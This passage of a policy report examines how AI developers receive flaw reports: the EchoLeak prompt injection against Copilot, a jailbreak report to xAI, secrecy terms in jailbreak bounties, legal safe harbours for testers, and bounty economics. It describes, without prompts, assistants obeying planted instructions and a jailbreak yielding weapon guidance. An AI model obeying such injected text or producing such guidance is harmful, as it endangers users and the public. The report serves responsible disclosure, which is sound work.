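There is still little evidence that the new form works, and nobody has yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to clearer wording and an "unknown" option for questions they could not answer. Most of the organisations consulted were North American or European, and small developers may struggle to connect their systems to the form. A single form can remove much of the clerical work, and several recipients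 have committed to accepting reports through it, but companies still decide whether to read them.

### Getting the right person to read it

Even a company with a good security team can be slow to triage an unfamiliar kind of flaw. According to Goldman, part of the delay over EchoLeak came from finding the right teams within Microsoft and explaining the vulnerability to them. Developers who advised on FLARE-AI asked for clear routes to their separate teams for security, privacy, safeguards and user support, because a report sent to the wrong team may go no further. Security researchers also warned that reports whose inputs differ by only a few words could flood a system, and suggested catching them with software that detects similar meaning instead of identical text.

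Barton-Cooper had a much worse experience with xAI in October 2025. He had found a universal jailbreak, but the company's bounty rules excluded problems with models and said to report them by email. He emailed screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This is his account, written with Gleave, and xAI may have acted on the report without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing cannot know whether to wait, try someone else at the company or warn other developers.

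Longpre and Appel argue that an email address alone is inadequate because it does not support anonymous reports, triage or a continuing exchange with the finder. The feedback buttons that Google recommends for content problems have similar limits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, received no acknowledgement, and found nowhere to describe a method of attack rather than a single bad answer. In their experience, researchers often need personal contacts at a company to get a serious finding noticed, and most have none. Gleave's organisation has such contacts, but he says developers still dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone whether and when to change their safeguards.

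Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may encourage silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. This is plausible, but they do not show that it explains any particular case, and an understaffed team would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report may not offer much protection, since the automated reply shows that the message arrived.

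Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), published advice in 2025 for companies that want to invite reports of jailbreaks. Their joint post, the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how far methods from cybersecurity can help with "safeguard bypasses". According to Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the two bodies want a company to have mature processes for security and disclosure first, because otherwise it may mishandle the reports it receives. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists several principles for the programme itself:

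- The company should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It should review its safeguards internally, and deal with the weaknesses it finds, before the programme opens.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

The principles apply to both paid and unpaid programmes. They draw on NCSC research and on AISI's experience evaluating safeguards and judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in which people attack AI agents. The advice to start with an internal review is particularly sensible, because a company that skips it will spend triage time, and perhaps bounty money, on weaknesses its own staff could have found. AISI and the NCSC warn that triage can be expensive even for a prepared company and that having a programme does not automatically make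 a model safer.

They offer less guidance on reports that concern more than one company. Their open questions include how to handle attacks that transfer between models, how to judge severity without knowing where someone will deploy a model, and how public a programme should be. Good management within each company would have helped Barton-Cooper get an answer from xAI, but it would not have helped him work out which other developers to alert.

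### A repair that outsiders cannot inspect

Because Copilot is an online service, Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer without asking them to install anything. Software that runs on users' own computers can stay exposed until each user installs the patch. Downloaded models have the same problem, because the developer cannot update every copy.

When a company makes a repair on its own servers, however, outsiders have little to examine. They can repeat the original attack and see that it fails, but as Microsoft discovered in May, a first fix can leave related problems open. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak to illustrate what an outside investigator would need, including a record of Copilot's defences against prompt injection and Microsoft's changes to them. The investigator would also need to know whether Copilot failed to recognise the planted instructions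 as untrustworthy, or recognised them and obeyed anyway. The first failure might call for better detection and the second for stricter limits on what the assistant may do. With this information, investigators could better judge whether the patch was adequate and how much risk remained.

Gruss thinks a lasting solution will require redesigning AI agents, because today's agents process trusted instructions and untrusted text together. His company was already offering protections to clients that use other agents, so it had a commercial reason to describe the danger as widespread. But Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A company that says it has fixed a prompt injection may well have closed one route and left the underlying weakness in place.

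### When the finder may publish

Aim didn't publish the vulnerability until Microsoft had finished fixing it. If Aim had applied CERT/CC's usual 45-day limit, it would have published by mid-March, before Microsoft first attempted a fix. A 90-day limit would have expired in April, or on 1 May at the latest, before the fix was complete. Both rules allow extra time in some cases, and a firm deadline might have made Microsoft work faster. But Gruss attributes part of the delay to the novelty of the problem, so an early deadline could also have exposed customers for no benefit.

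Publishing the details months earlier could have helped other companies whose products might have had the same weakness. Gruss was concerned about Salesforce's Agentforce, among others, and Aim hoped that publication would make other vendors "wake up". The dozen previous cases that Willison mentions had already given these vendors some warning of the general danger, though.

The finders of Whisper Leak had to choose a single publication date for 28 providers. They waited until November 2025, about five months after the first notices, to give willing companies time to act. Companies that ignored the notices had as much time as the others, but their users were presumably still exposed at publication. In ordinary software, finders accept this risk because the prospect of publication pressures slow vendors, and because users who know about a vulnerability can sometimes protect themselves.

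Both reasons are weaker for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. The potential victims cannot protect themselves by switching to another chatbot, and anyone who reads the published jailbreak may be able to use it. A responsible finder therefore cannot threaten to publish it, and loses the main leverage that finders have in software disclosure.

OpenAI and Anthropic handle this danger by contract. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require participants to apply and to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). According to the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic's programme forbids participants to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent.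 Unlike an embargo, these restrictions have no agreed end and continue until the company chooses to lift them.

Some of this secrecy has a good safety reason. Publishing a working attack before the developer fixes the model could give it to people who want to cause mass harm. Some secrecy may be justified even after the fix, because the same technique might work on another company's model, and any dangerous instructions the model has already written remain dangerous.

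But if a jailbreak still works on other companies' models, those companies need to know about it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the agreements do not clearly allow a finder to tell them, so finders must either risk breaking a contract or say nothing. The first company could warn the others itself, but no outsider can check whether it has. Permanent secrecy also prevents governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how long companies take to repair them. That information would not help an attacker much, and some of it would embarrass the company.

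The terms may also drive away the people the programmes are meant to attract. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation may not pay. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for its GPT-5.5 model, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their reports, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report. One was interested in the subject but said the NDA was a lot to ask. We can't tell from forum comments how many capable researchers stay away. The secrecy was supposed to keep people from publishing jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many who find them post them on X instead of reporting them.

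They propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Finders could also notify governments and other affected developers. This resembles CERT/CC's practice of publishing vulnerabilities without attack code, and it would preserve most of the safety benefit of the current terms.

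Anthropic already gives finders more freedom for one type of jailbreak. After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, the company opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks of that model that could help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic and report the same technique to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure and want the same terms for biological and other jailbreaks. Defenders can often patch software against a cyberattack but have no equivalent way to protect people from a pathogen, which justifies stricter secrecy about the prompts and outputs of a biological jailbreak. It is a poor reason to stop a finder from privately warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

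## The legal position of people who test AI systems

A non-disclosure agreement binds only the people who join a private programme, but anyone who tests a commercial AI system has accepted the company's terms of use, which often forbid such testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar methods. Companies write these terms to deter criminals, but the terms also apply to people who only want to report a flaw.

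An AI company may close a good-faith tester's account. It might also sue the tester under laws against unauthorised access to computers or against breaking technical locks on copyrighted work. AI researchers have lost accounts, but so far they have mostly feared lawsuits rather than faced them.

### Lost accounts and feared lawsuits

Unlike search engines, the leading AI models generally require an account to study, and researchers often need the same account for other work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, the image generator Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge how many suspensions there were or whether any were justified.

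The one case the paper describes is that of Reid Southen, an artist whose research suggested that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation and gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people opening new accounts. Southen is one of the paper's authors, and he was investigating copying rather than jailbreaks, but his experience shows how thoroughly a company can shut someone out. Of the seven companies in the study, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have any way to appeal.

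The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law on computer misuse, allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A chatbot's customers have permission to send it text, so a court would have to decide whether sending forbidden text exceeds that permission. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are also crimes.

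Security researchers have faced action under the CFAA over ordinary software. For AI, the nearest example Longpre and colleagues give is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the *New York Times*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent that had already sued, which is different from suing a volunteer who reports a jailbreak. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) for the Federation of American Scientists, accordingly describes the threat to safety researchers as implicit in the companies' terms.

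Fear can change what researchers study even if nobody sues them. Researchers told Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues that they chose milder tests or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking an account. These informal conversations were with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they cannot show how many others gave up. In a talk for FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers may also worry about their chances of working for the companies they test.

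### Promises not to sue and not to ban

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour for anyone who does good-faith research under the company's disclosure policy. The company would promise to:

- bring no legal action, including any claim under the DMCA;
- treat the research as authorised under the CFAA;
- waive any terms of use that would otherwise forbid it;
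- make the researcher's good faith known if someone else sues.

A company could keep all these promises and still end the research by closing the researcher's account. The other commitment, a technical safe harbour, would therefore require the company to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account closed by mistake. In exchange, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid harming users. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. Both commitments would cover every kind of output that the usage policy prohibits, including output obtained by jailbreaks, and the company would not be the only judge of good faith.

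Companies have a serious reason for caution, because malicious users can pose as researchers. A criminal seeking a model's help with a weapon and a researcher testing whether the model will refuse may type the same request. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues accept that telling them apart at reasonable cost is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour. A legal safe harbour is easier to defend because it depends on what people do rather than who they claim to be. Someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would lose the protection when a court examined their conduct.

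That judgement may come too late if the company has left the account open and the model has already given a dangerous answer. Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong, because a less capable criminal might need the company's leniency to find them, even if a hostile state may not.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting universities, non-profits or public bodies vet researchers in advance. Each institution would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social-media data. Vetting by an institution would give a company better evidence than an applicant's word, but the company could choose only friendly institutions, and the scheme would do little for capable testers who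 don't belong to one. The fallback is a published appeals process, ideally with independent review, that could restore wrongly suspended accounts.

### What companies have promised since

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for independent AI evaluation. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its own safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it left some doubt about which activities qualified. Meta and Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. By June, several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government required them to, according to Klyman and colleagues, who blame cautious legal departments.

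The bounty platform HackerOne has since written standard terms that any of its clients can adopt. HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January as an addition to its 2022 terms for ordinary software. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of use, and support researchers if third parties bring claims. HackerOne named Anthropic among its customers at the launch but did not name any company that had adopted the new terms.

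HackerOne's client guide, *Safe Harbor*, addresses some of the complaints from 2024. The organisation cannot decide alone that research was in bad faith, and it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. However, clients have to select the AI safe harbour themselves, whereas the one for ordinary software is on by default in new programmes. The promise also deals mainly with legal action and covers the restoration of closed accounts in much less detail than the 2024 proposal.

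### Where a company's promise stops

HackerOne's AI terms cover "safety bypasses", which should include jailbreaks, but adopting them "does not change the program scopes", and many bounties exclude jailbreaks. The exclusion might mean only that the company will not pay for jailbreaks, or it might mean that testers have no permission to try them. GitHub, for example, authorises research "conducted consistent with this policy", so a tester who goes outside such a policy cannot be sure of protection. A company could remove the doubt by stating that its safe harbour also covers research it does not reward.

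Definitions of good faith can also narrow the protection a company promises researchers. The US Justice Department's definition requires researchers to avoid harming individuals or the public. IBM (2025) uses similar wording in its safe harbour but also requires researchers to avoid harming IBM. A company could read such a clause as covering embarrassment from an unwelcome finding, although IBM may have intended only to protect its systems.

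Another limit is that a company can give up only its own rights. HackerOne's terms apply to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a coding tool runs on another company's model, the tool's operator cannot stop the model's developer from suing the tester or blocking their access. The operator can at most explain that it approved the testing of its own product.

A company cannot decide whom the state prosecutes. Its authorisation should help a tester accused of unauthorised access, but prosecutors do not have to accept the company's view. GitHub promises not to report good-faith violations to the police, but someone else might. Some tests are illegal even with the company's permission, because in certain jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly make a model produce certain kinds of image. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidance on such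 tests and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours.

### American law

In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, reported in May 2026 that the policy was still in force. But the policy does not bind courts, private litigants or the states, and Congress has not written it into the CFAA.

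The policy also protects AI researchers unevenly. It defines good-faith research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", which clearly covers finding that an assistant leaks its users' mail, but less clearly covers getting a chatbot to produce hate speech. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had to broaden the definition to include safety research, and prosecutors do not have to accept that broader definition.

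Researchers also asked for an exemption from Section 1201. The US Copyright Office considers such requests every three years, and its head, the Register of Copyrights, can recommend an exemption only if the preponderance of the evidence supports it (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024, final rule). The proposed exemption would have covered "trustworthiness" research on AI, including research on biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported an exemption.

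The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption in October 2024. She acknowledged that the trustworthiness of AI was important, but concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their platforms rather than from Section 1201, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (the rule, quoted in Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all her recommendations (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

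Perlmutter's reasoning is persuasive about closed accounts, because no copyright exemption can make a company reopen one. But a researcher worried about a DMCA claim still has no specific exemption to rely on. Klyman and colleagues supported the request but agreed that an exemption would not be enough, since researchers could still face claims under the CFAA. Exemptions are decided every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027, and *Policy Pulse* reports that researchers plan to ask again.

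Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. Klyman and colleagues want Congress to explicitly extend the safe harbour for social media research in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, because the current draft probably excludes the services through which people use AI models. Unlike a company's promise, a statute could bind other companies and the courts, but it would have to address account closures separately from lawsuits.

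### Reform in Britain and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and, as of May 2026, gave good-faith researchers no specific defence. Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after someone wrongly linked his research to the 2017 WannaCry attack. His case concerned ordinary security work, and it is uncertain whether the Act also applies to a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account.

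A 2025 Portuguese decree that implements NIS2, a European Union directive on cybersecurity, also protects good-faith researchers who act without explicit permission. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), they may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately and must not install malware or disrupt services. Within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed, they must also delete any data they obtained. These rules suit flaws that leak users' data, but it is again unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

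The CyberUp Campaign, which wants Britain to follow Portugal's example, lists Belgium, France, Germany, the United States and others as countries that already protect researchers. Grouping them together obscures differences between their protections, since the American one rests largely on a prosecution policy. CyberUp proposes a legal defence based on the balance of harm and benefit, the steps taken to limit risk, and the researcher's intent and competence.

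The British government has accepted the need to reform the Computer Misuse Act. The King's Speech of May 2026 included the reform in a planned National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The government says it wants to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals" and give the police new powers, according to DLA Piper's *UK* (2026). Security specialists have warned that the planned legal defence may help only a very small share of researchers, according to The Mainstream's *UK cybercrime law reform proposals face criticism from security experts*. A defence for professionals could easily leave out amateurs who find jailbreaks by experimenting with a chatbot at home.

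## What a cash reward changes, and what it costs

A legal defence removes one reason to stay silent about a flaw, but it doesn't motivate anyone to spend weeks looking for one. Disclosure rules set out whom a finder should tell, how long to wait and what to leave out when publishing. Pay affects whether anyone looks for flaws and, since several buyers may want the same information, whom the finder tells.

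An early proposal to apply bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure to AI appeared in a 2023 forum post, *Recommendation*, addressed to companies with advanced machine-learning products. At the time, when a company released a chatbot, people on Twitter would compete for notoriety by making it misbehave, and their prompts became public before the company could respond. *Recommendation* proposed that companies adopt a disclosure policy with a reasonable waiting period, decide what they would pay for, and have someone read the reports. It also called for an easy way for companies with similar products to warn each other.

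The post suggested guidance on what was worth reporting, since a company whose chatbot is still bad at arithmetic does not want a report of every multiplication error. It predicted that none of this would happen by default, because companies were moving fast and nobody made it a priority. It also gave a reason a company might prefer to block testers. Fixing a response to a very unusual input may do little for ordinary users, while the publicity hurts the product. The post did not discuss how much to pay or the cost of reading reports, and both questions have since become pressing.

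### The finder's sum

Someone deciding whether to look for a flaw can estimate the expected gain like this:

expected gain = (chance the report is valid × chance of being first × reward) − cost of the work

Suppose a finder thinks a project has a 0.3 chance of producing a valid report, and that a valid report has a 0.5 chance of being the first to describe the flaw. If the reward is $10,000 and the work costs $1,200 in time and fees, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × $10,000 − $1,200, or $300.

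That average comes with a large risk. The finder has a 15% chance of ending up $8,800 ahead and an 85% chance of losing $1,200. After ten such projects, the finder still has about a one-in-five chance of having received no reward (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20).

The company influences other parts of this sum besides the reward. Vague scope rules lower the chance that it will accept a report. Slow repairs lower the chance of being first, because other people can find the same flaw while it remains open. If that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected gain drops to zero. A larger crowd of researchers also lowers the chance of being first. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that Zrahia and three co-authors found a disproportionate rise in valid but duplicate reports when the COVID-19 pandemic brought more researchers to a bounty platform.

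### Selling, publishing or keeping quiet

Someone who has already found a flaw has done the work, so only the possible returns matter. If the finder sells it, the buyer's price replaces the bounty. Research by Luca Allodi, which Oyama and colleagues cite, found that exploit prices in underground markets are comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties. But a seller takes on legal risk and has to trust the buyer, and many finders would refuse on principle.

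The temptation also depends on what the flaw can be used for. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has argued that stolen social-media logins are worth little to criminals, while access to bank accounts is easy to turn into money. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used this argument to explain why financial companies on HackerOne seemed to receive fewer valid reports than others, though banks may also just have better security. By the same reasoning, a prompt injection that steals the contents of mailboxes should attract criminal buyers, while a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear is worth almost nothing to them.

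A finder may also try to get paid twice for the same flaw. In 2022 the security company Sophos paid $20,000 for a report of an unknown vulnerability in one of its products, and later found that attackers had already been using it before the report arrived. The finder claimed to be in Japan, but the device's internet address pointed to China. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says there is not enough evidence to tie the finder to the attacks.

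A hacker who publishes a flaw immediately gives up the bounty but gains attention, which can be valuable. Sridhar and Ng mention the benefits of reputation among other hackers, job offers and consulting work, and report that companies attract many more hackers once they start publishing the vulnerabilities found on HackerOne. A company can therefore compete with immediate publication by crediting finders and letting them write about the flaw once it is fixed. A permanent non-disclosure agreement removes that benefit, so the company may have to offer more cash.

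A higher reward may not persuade people to report a vulnerability, because they lose nothing by staying silent. In a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers, nearly 25% said they had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability, so a safe way to report mattered more to them than the size of a bounty.

### The vendor's sum

The company has to pay for checking bad reports as well as rewarding good ones:

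cost per valid report = reward + (triage cost per report ÷ share of reports that are valid)

Suppose a company spends $100 to check each report. If 20% are valid, it checks five reports for each valid one and spends $500 on triage on top of the reward. If only 2% are valid, it checks fifty and spends $5,000. If the reward is $1,000, the total cost per valid report rises from $1,500 to $6,000, and the company gets no better information.

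Sophos provides real numbers for part of this calculation. Since opening its public programme in December 2017, it has received 7,091 submissions and paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities, or about 19%. The rewards came to $599,695, an average of about $447. If each submission had cost $100 to check, triage would have cost about $528 per paid vulnerability, more than the reward itself. (The share of valid reports may be somewhat higher than 19%, since a duplicate can be correct and still earn nothing.)

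Comparisons between bounties and salaries often leave this cost out. Sridhar and Ng cite an analysis that compared the average programme's annual cost of $85,000 with the higher cost of two software engineers in Britain. The programme's cost worked out at about $545 for each of 156 vulnerabilities, but that excluded platform subscriptions, programme management and the staff time spent sifting reports. The company also has to repair the flaws, but it would have to do that however it learned of them.

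### Evidence from ordinary software

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two browsers. Both programmes seemed better value than hiring full-time security researchers, and SecurityWeek reported that the advantage ranged from two to hundreds of times.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
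| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched vulnerabilities in security advisories that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Chrome offered a low expected payment with a chance of a large one, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. Most people rewarded by either programme received only one reward, and the work usually paid less than a full-time job. These findings fit the finder's sum above. But the study could not show what would have happened without bounties, and some finders might have reported their vulnerabilities without payment.

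Bounties also become less productive with age. For *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues collected data on rewards and dates from 35 public HackerOne programmes. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme would produce about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many after a year. Programmes varied a good deal, however. Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and the social network VKontakte's peaked months after launch.

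Maillart and colleagues attribute the decline to finders' incentives as well as to the shrinking supply of easy bugs. Each discovery makes the next one less likely, and rewards for later bugs, though higher on average, don't rise enough to make up for this. Finders therefore do better by moving to a new programme. To keep bug reports coming in, a company has to raise rewards, open more of its products to testing or recruit new researchers. Recruiting seems to work well, because the number of bugs found rose faster than the number of researchers taking part. Each researcher brings different skills and habits, and can find only so many bugs before running out of ideas.

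Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 1% rise in the reward increases valid reports by only 0.1% to 0.2% at the median HackerOne programme, a very low price elasticity of supply. They analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020. A simple comparison of rewards and reports could be misleading because busy programmes may be slow to repair bugs, and a successful platform attracts new clients. Sridhar and Ng therefore used earlier repair times and the number of recent data breaches in the news to separate cause from effect.

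At that elasticity, doubling rewards would increase valid reports by about 7% to 15%. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so it would spend $4,000 a month if it paid $1,000 for each. At $2,000 each, it would receive 4.3 to 4.6 reports and spend around $9,000. Each additional report would cost roughly $9,000 to $16,000, because the higher reward also goes to everyone who would have reported anyway.

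Sridhar and Ng conclude that hackers are motivated largely by things other than money and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties. A company's revenue and fame made little practical difference to the number of reports. Ng worked at HackerOne, which had a stake in both conclusions. Sridhar and Ng could not measure how severe the bugs were, and they think they probably underestimated the effect of price. HackerOne's programme managers told them that newcomers care least about the amount, while the best hackers, who have more choice, care much more.

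A later study of Google supports that distinction. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, by up to 200% for the most serious bugs. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the months before and after, using 957 vulnerabilities from 487 researchers, and also examined Google programmes whose rewards had not changed. The number of high-value bugs rose, partly because experienced participants shifted to more valuable targets and partly because skilled researchers joined the programme.

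Most of the people who wrote the paper work at Google. The company launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted some of the extra attention, so the paper repeats its analysis without cloud bugs. No other large bounty programme raised its rewards in the same period, so Google may also have drawn researchers away from competitors. If every company doubled its top reward, each would probably gain less than Google did.

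The two studies are compatible if higher rewards affect what people look for more than how many reports they send. Sridhar and Ng counted valid reports regardless of severity, whereas Google raised rewards most for the bugs it most wanted to find. A company should therefore expect more from offering a high reward for a well-defined, serious flaw than from raising all its rewards.

### A race against attackers

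Bounties may also help a company by letting friendly finders reach a vulnerability before attackers do. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, represent this as a race. The vendor first announces its rewards. Then *n* ethical experts and *m* attackers decide how hard to search for a severe vulnerability, and only the first to find it gains anything. The reward that maximises the vendor's profit is:

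*p* = ½[*L* + (*c*ₑ/*c*ₐ)*W* − *r*] − ½(*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* − 1)*c*ₑ/(*mK*)

Here *L* is the vendor's loss from a severe breach, *W* is what an attacker expects to earn, and *r* is the value of the reputation an ethical finder gains. The terms *c*ₑ and *c*ₐ measure how costly searching is for experts and attackers, and *K* is the probability that the released product still contains a severe vulnerability.

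In the first bracket, each extra dollar of breach loss raises the best reward by 50 cents, and each extra dollar of reputational value lowers it by the same amount. If attackers stand to earn more, the company has to pay more to keep up. The second part lowers the reward when so many people are searching that money does little to change who wins. If the whole expression is negative, the company does better without a cash reward.

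Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a feasible bounty programme always increases the vendor's expected profit, but they count a programme as feasible only if the best reward is above zero, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. They discuss the burden of triage but leave its cost out of the profit calculation. They also assume that no one switches between selling flaws and reporting them, so the model cannot show whether a higher bounty would persuade a seller to report.

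A bounty programme that is profitable for a vendor may be good or bad for society. The reward is a transfer from the company to the finder, as Oyama and colleagues point out, so the benefit to society is the harm prevented minus the effort of searching, checking and repairing. That benefit depends on whether an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw, which Atefi and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, treat as central to the value of a report. Oyama and colleagues cite figures from RAND, a research organisation, that put the rate at which two parties find the same vulnerability at under 1% within 90 days but about 40% over fourteen years. A repair may therefore prevent little harm at first but much more over the life of the product.

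Private markets can also make matters worse. Gal-Or and colleagues cite work by Kannan and Telang, who found that profit-seeking middlemen in the vulnerability market had an incentive to leak information, which could leave society worse off than a public coordinator like CERT would.

### What may not carry over to AI

All these studies were designed around conventional software, where the company can usually tell who reported a flaw first. Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to define, so someone who finds a jailbreak cannot easily estimate the chance of being first, and a cautious finder will expect to earn less.

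Gal-Or and colleagues also assume that an attack usually alerts the vendor, which then closes the vulnerability. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in a private session may alert nobody, and many people can use the same technique without interfering with each other. An ethical finder may therefore prevent most of the harm even if attackers found the technique first. If the victims are strangers to the company, however, *L* may not include their losses, and the company will pay too little for reports that would protect them. This is one reason some people want public money for bounties.

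The decline that Maillart and colleagues observed might be slower for AI, because companies replace their models often and each new version may introduce new flaws or bring back old ones. Finding a flaw may also require less specialist knowledge, which would attract more people but probably also more weak reports. The low elasticity is perhaps the result least certain to carry over. A hobbyist who enjoys tricking a chatbot may hardly care about the reward, but someone with the training to judge whether an answer would help make a pathogen can charge for their time elsewhere.

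### When reports cost almost nothing to write

Language models have changed both calculations by making plausible reports very cheap to produce. Suppose someone can have a model write one for $5, and only 1% of such reports are valid. With the same $10,000 reward and 0.5 chance of being first, the expected gain per report is 0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000 − $5, or $45. Because the sender doesn't pay for triage, it makes sense for them to send as many as possible. But at $100 a report, the company spends $10,000 on triage for each valid one, on top of the reward.

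This happened to curl, an open-source tool for transferring data. It had run a bounty through HackerOne since April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it would stop offering rewards at the end of January 2026. He had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts. Public ridicule worked somewhat better, though not well enough.

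Stenberg does not regard AI itself as the problem and, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. In 2025 he acknowledged that even reducing the reward would drive away some highly skilled professionals. Ending the reward removes the incentive to send rubbish, but a serious finder loses more money than someone who spent $5 on a report.

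Larger organisations had similar trouble. Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. Google paused product reports to its open-source programme in 2026. At Sophos, one submission was so vivid that engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce it before they realised it was invented. That work must have cost far more than the $100 in the example above, so an average triage cost can hide a few very expensive reports.

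### Deposits, track records and proof

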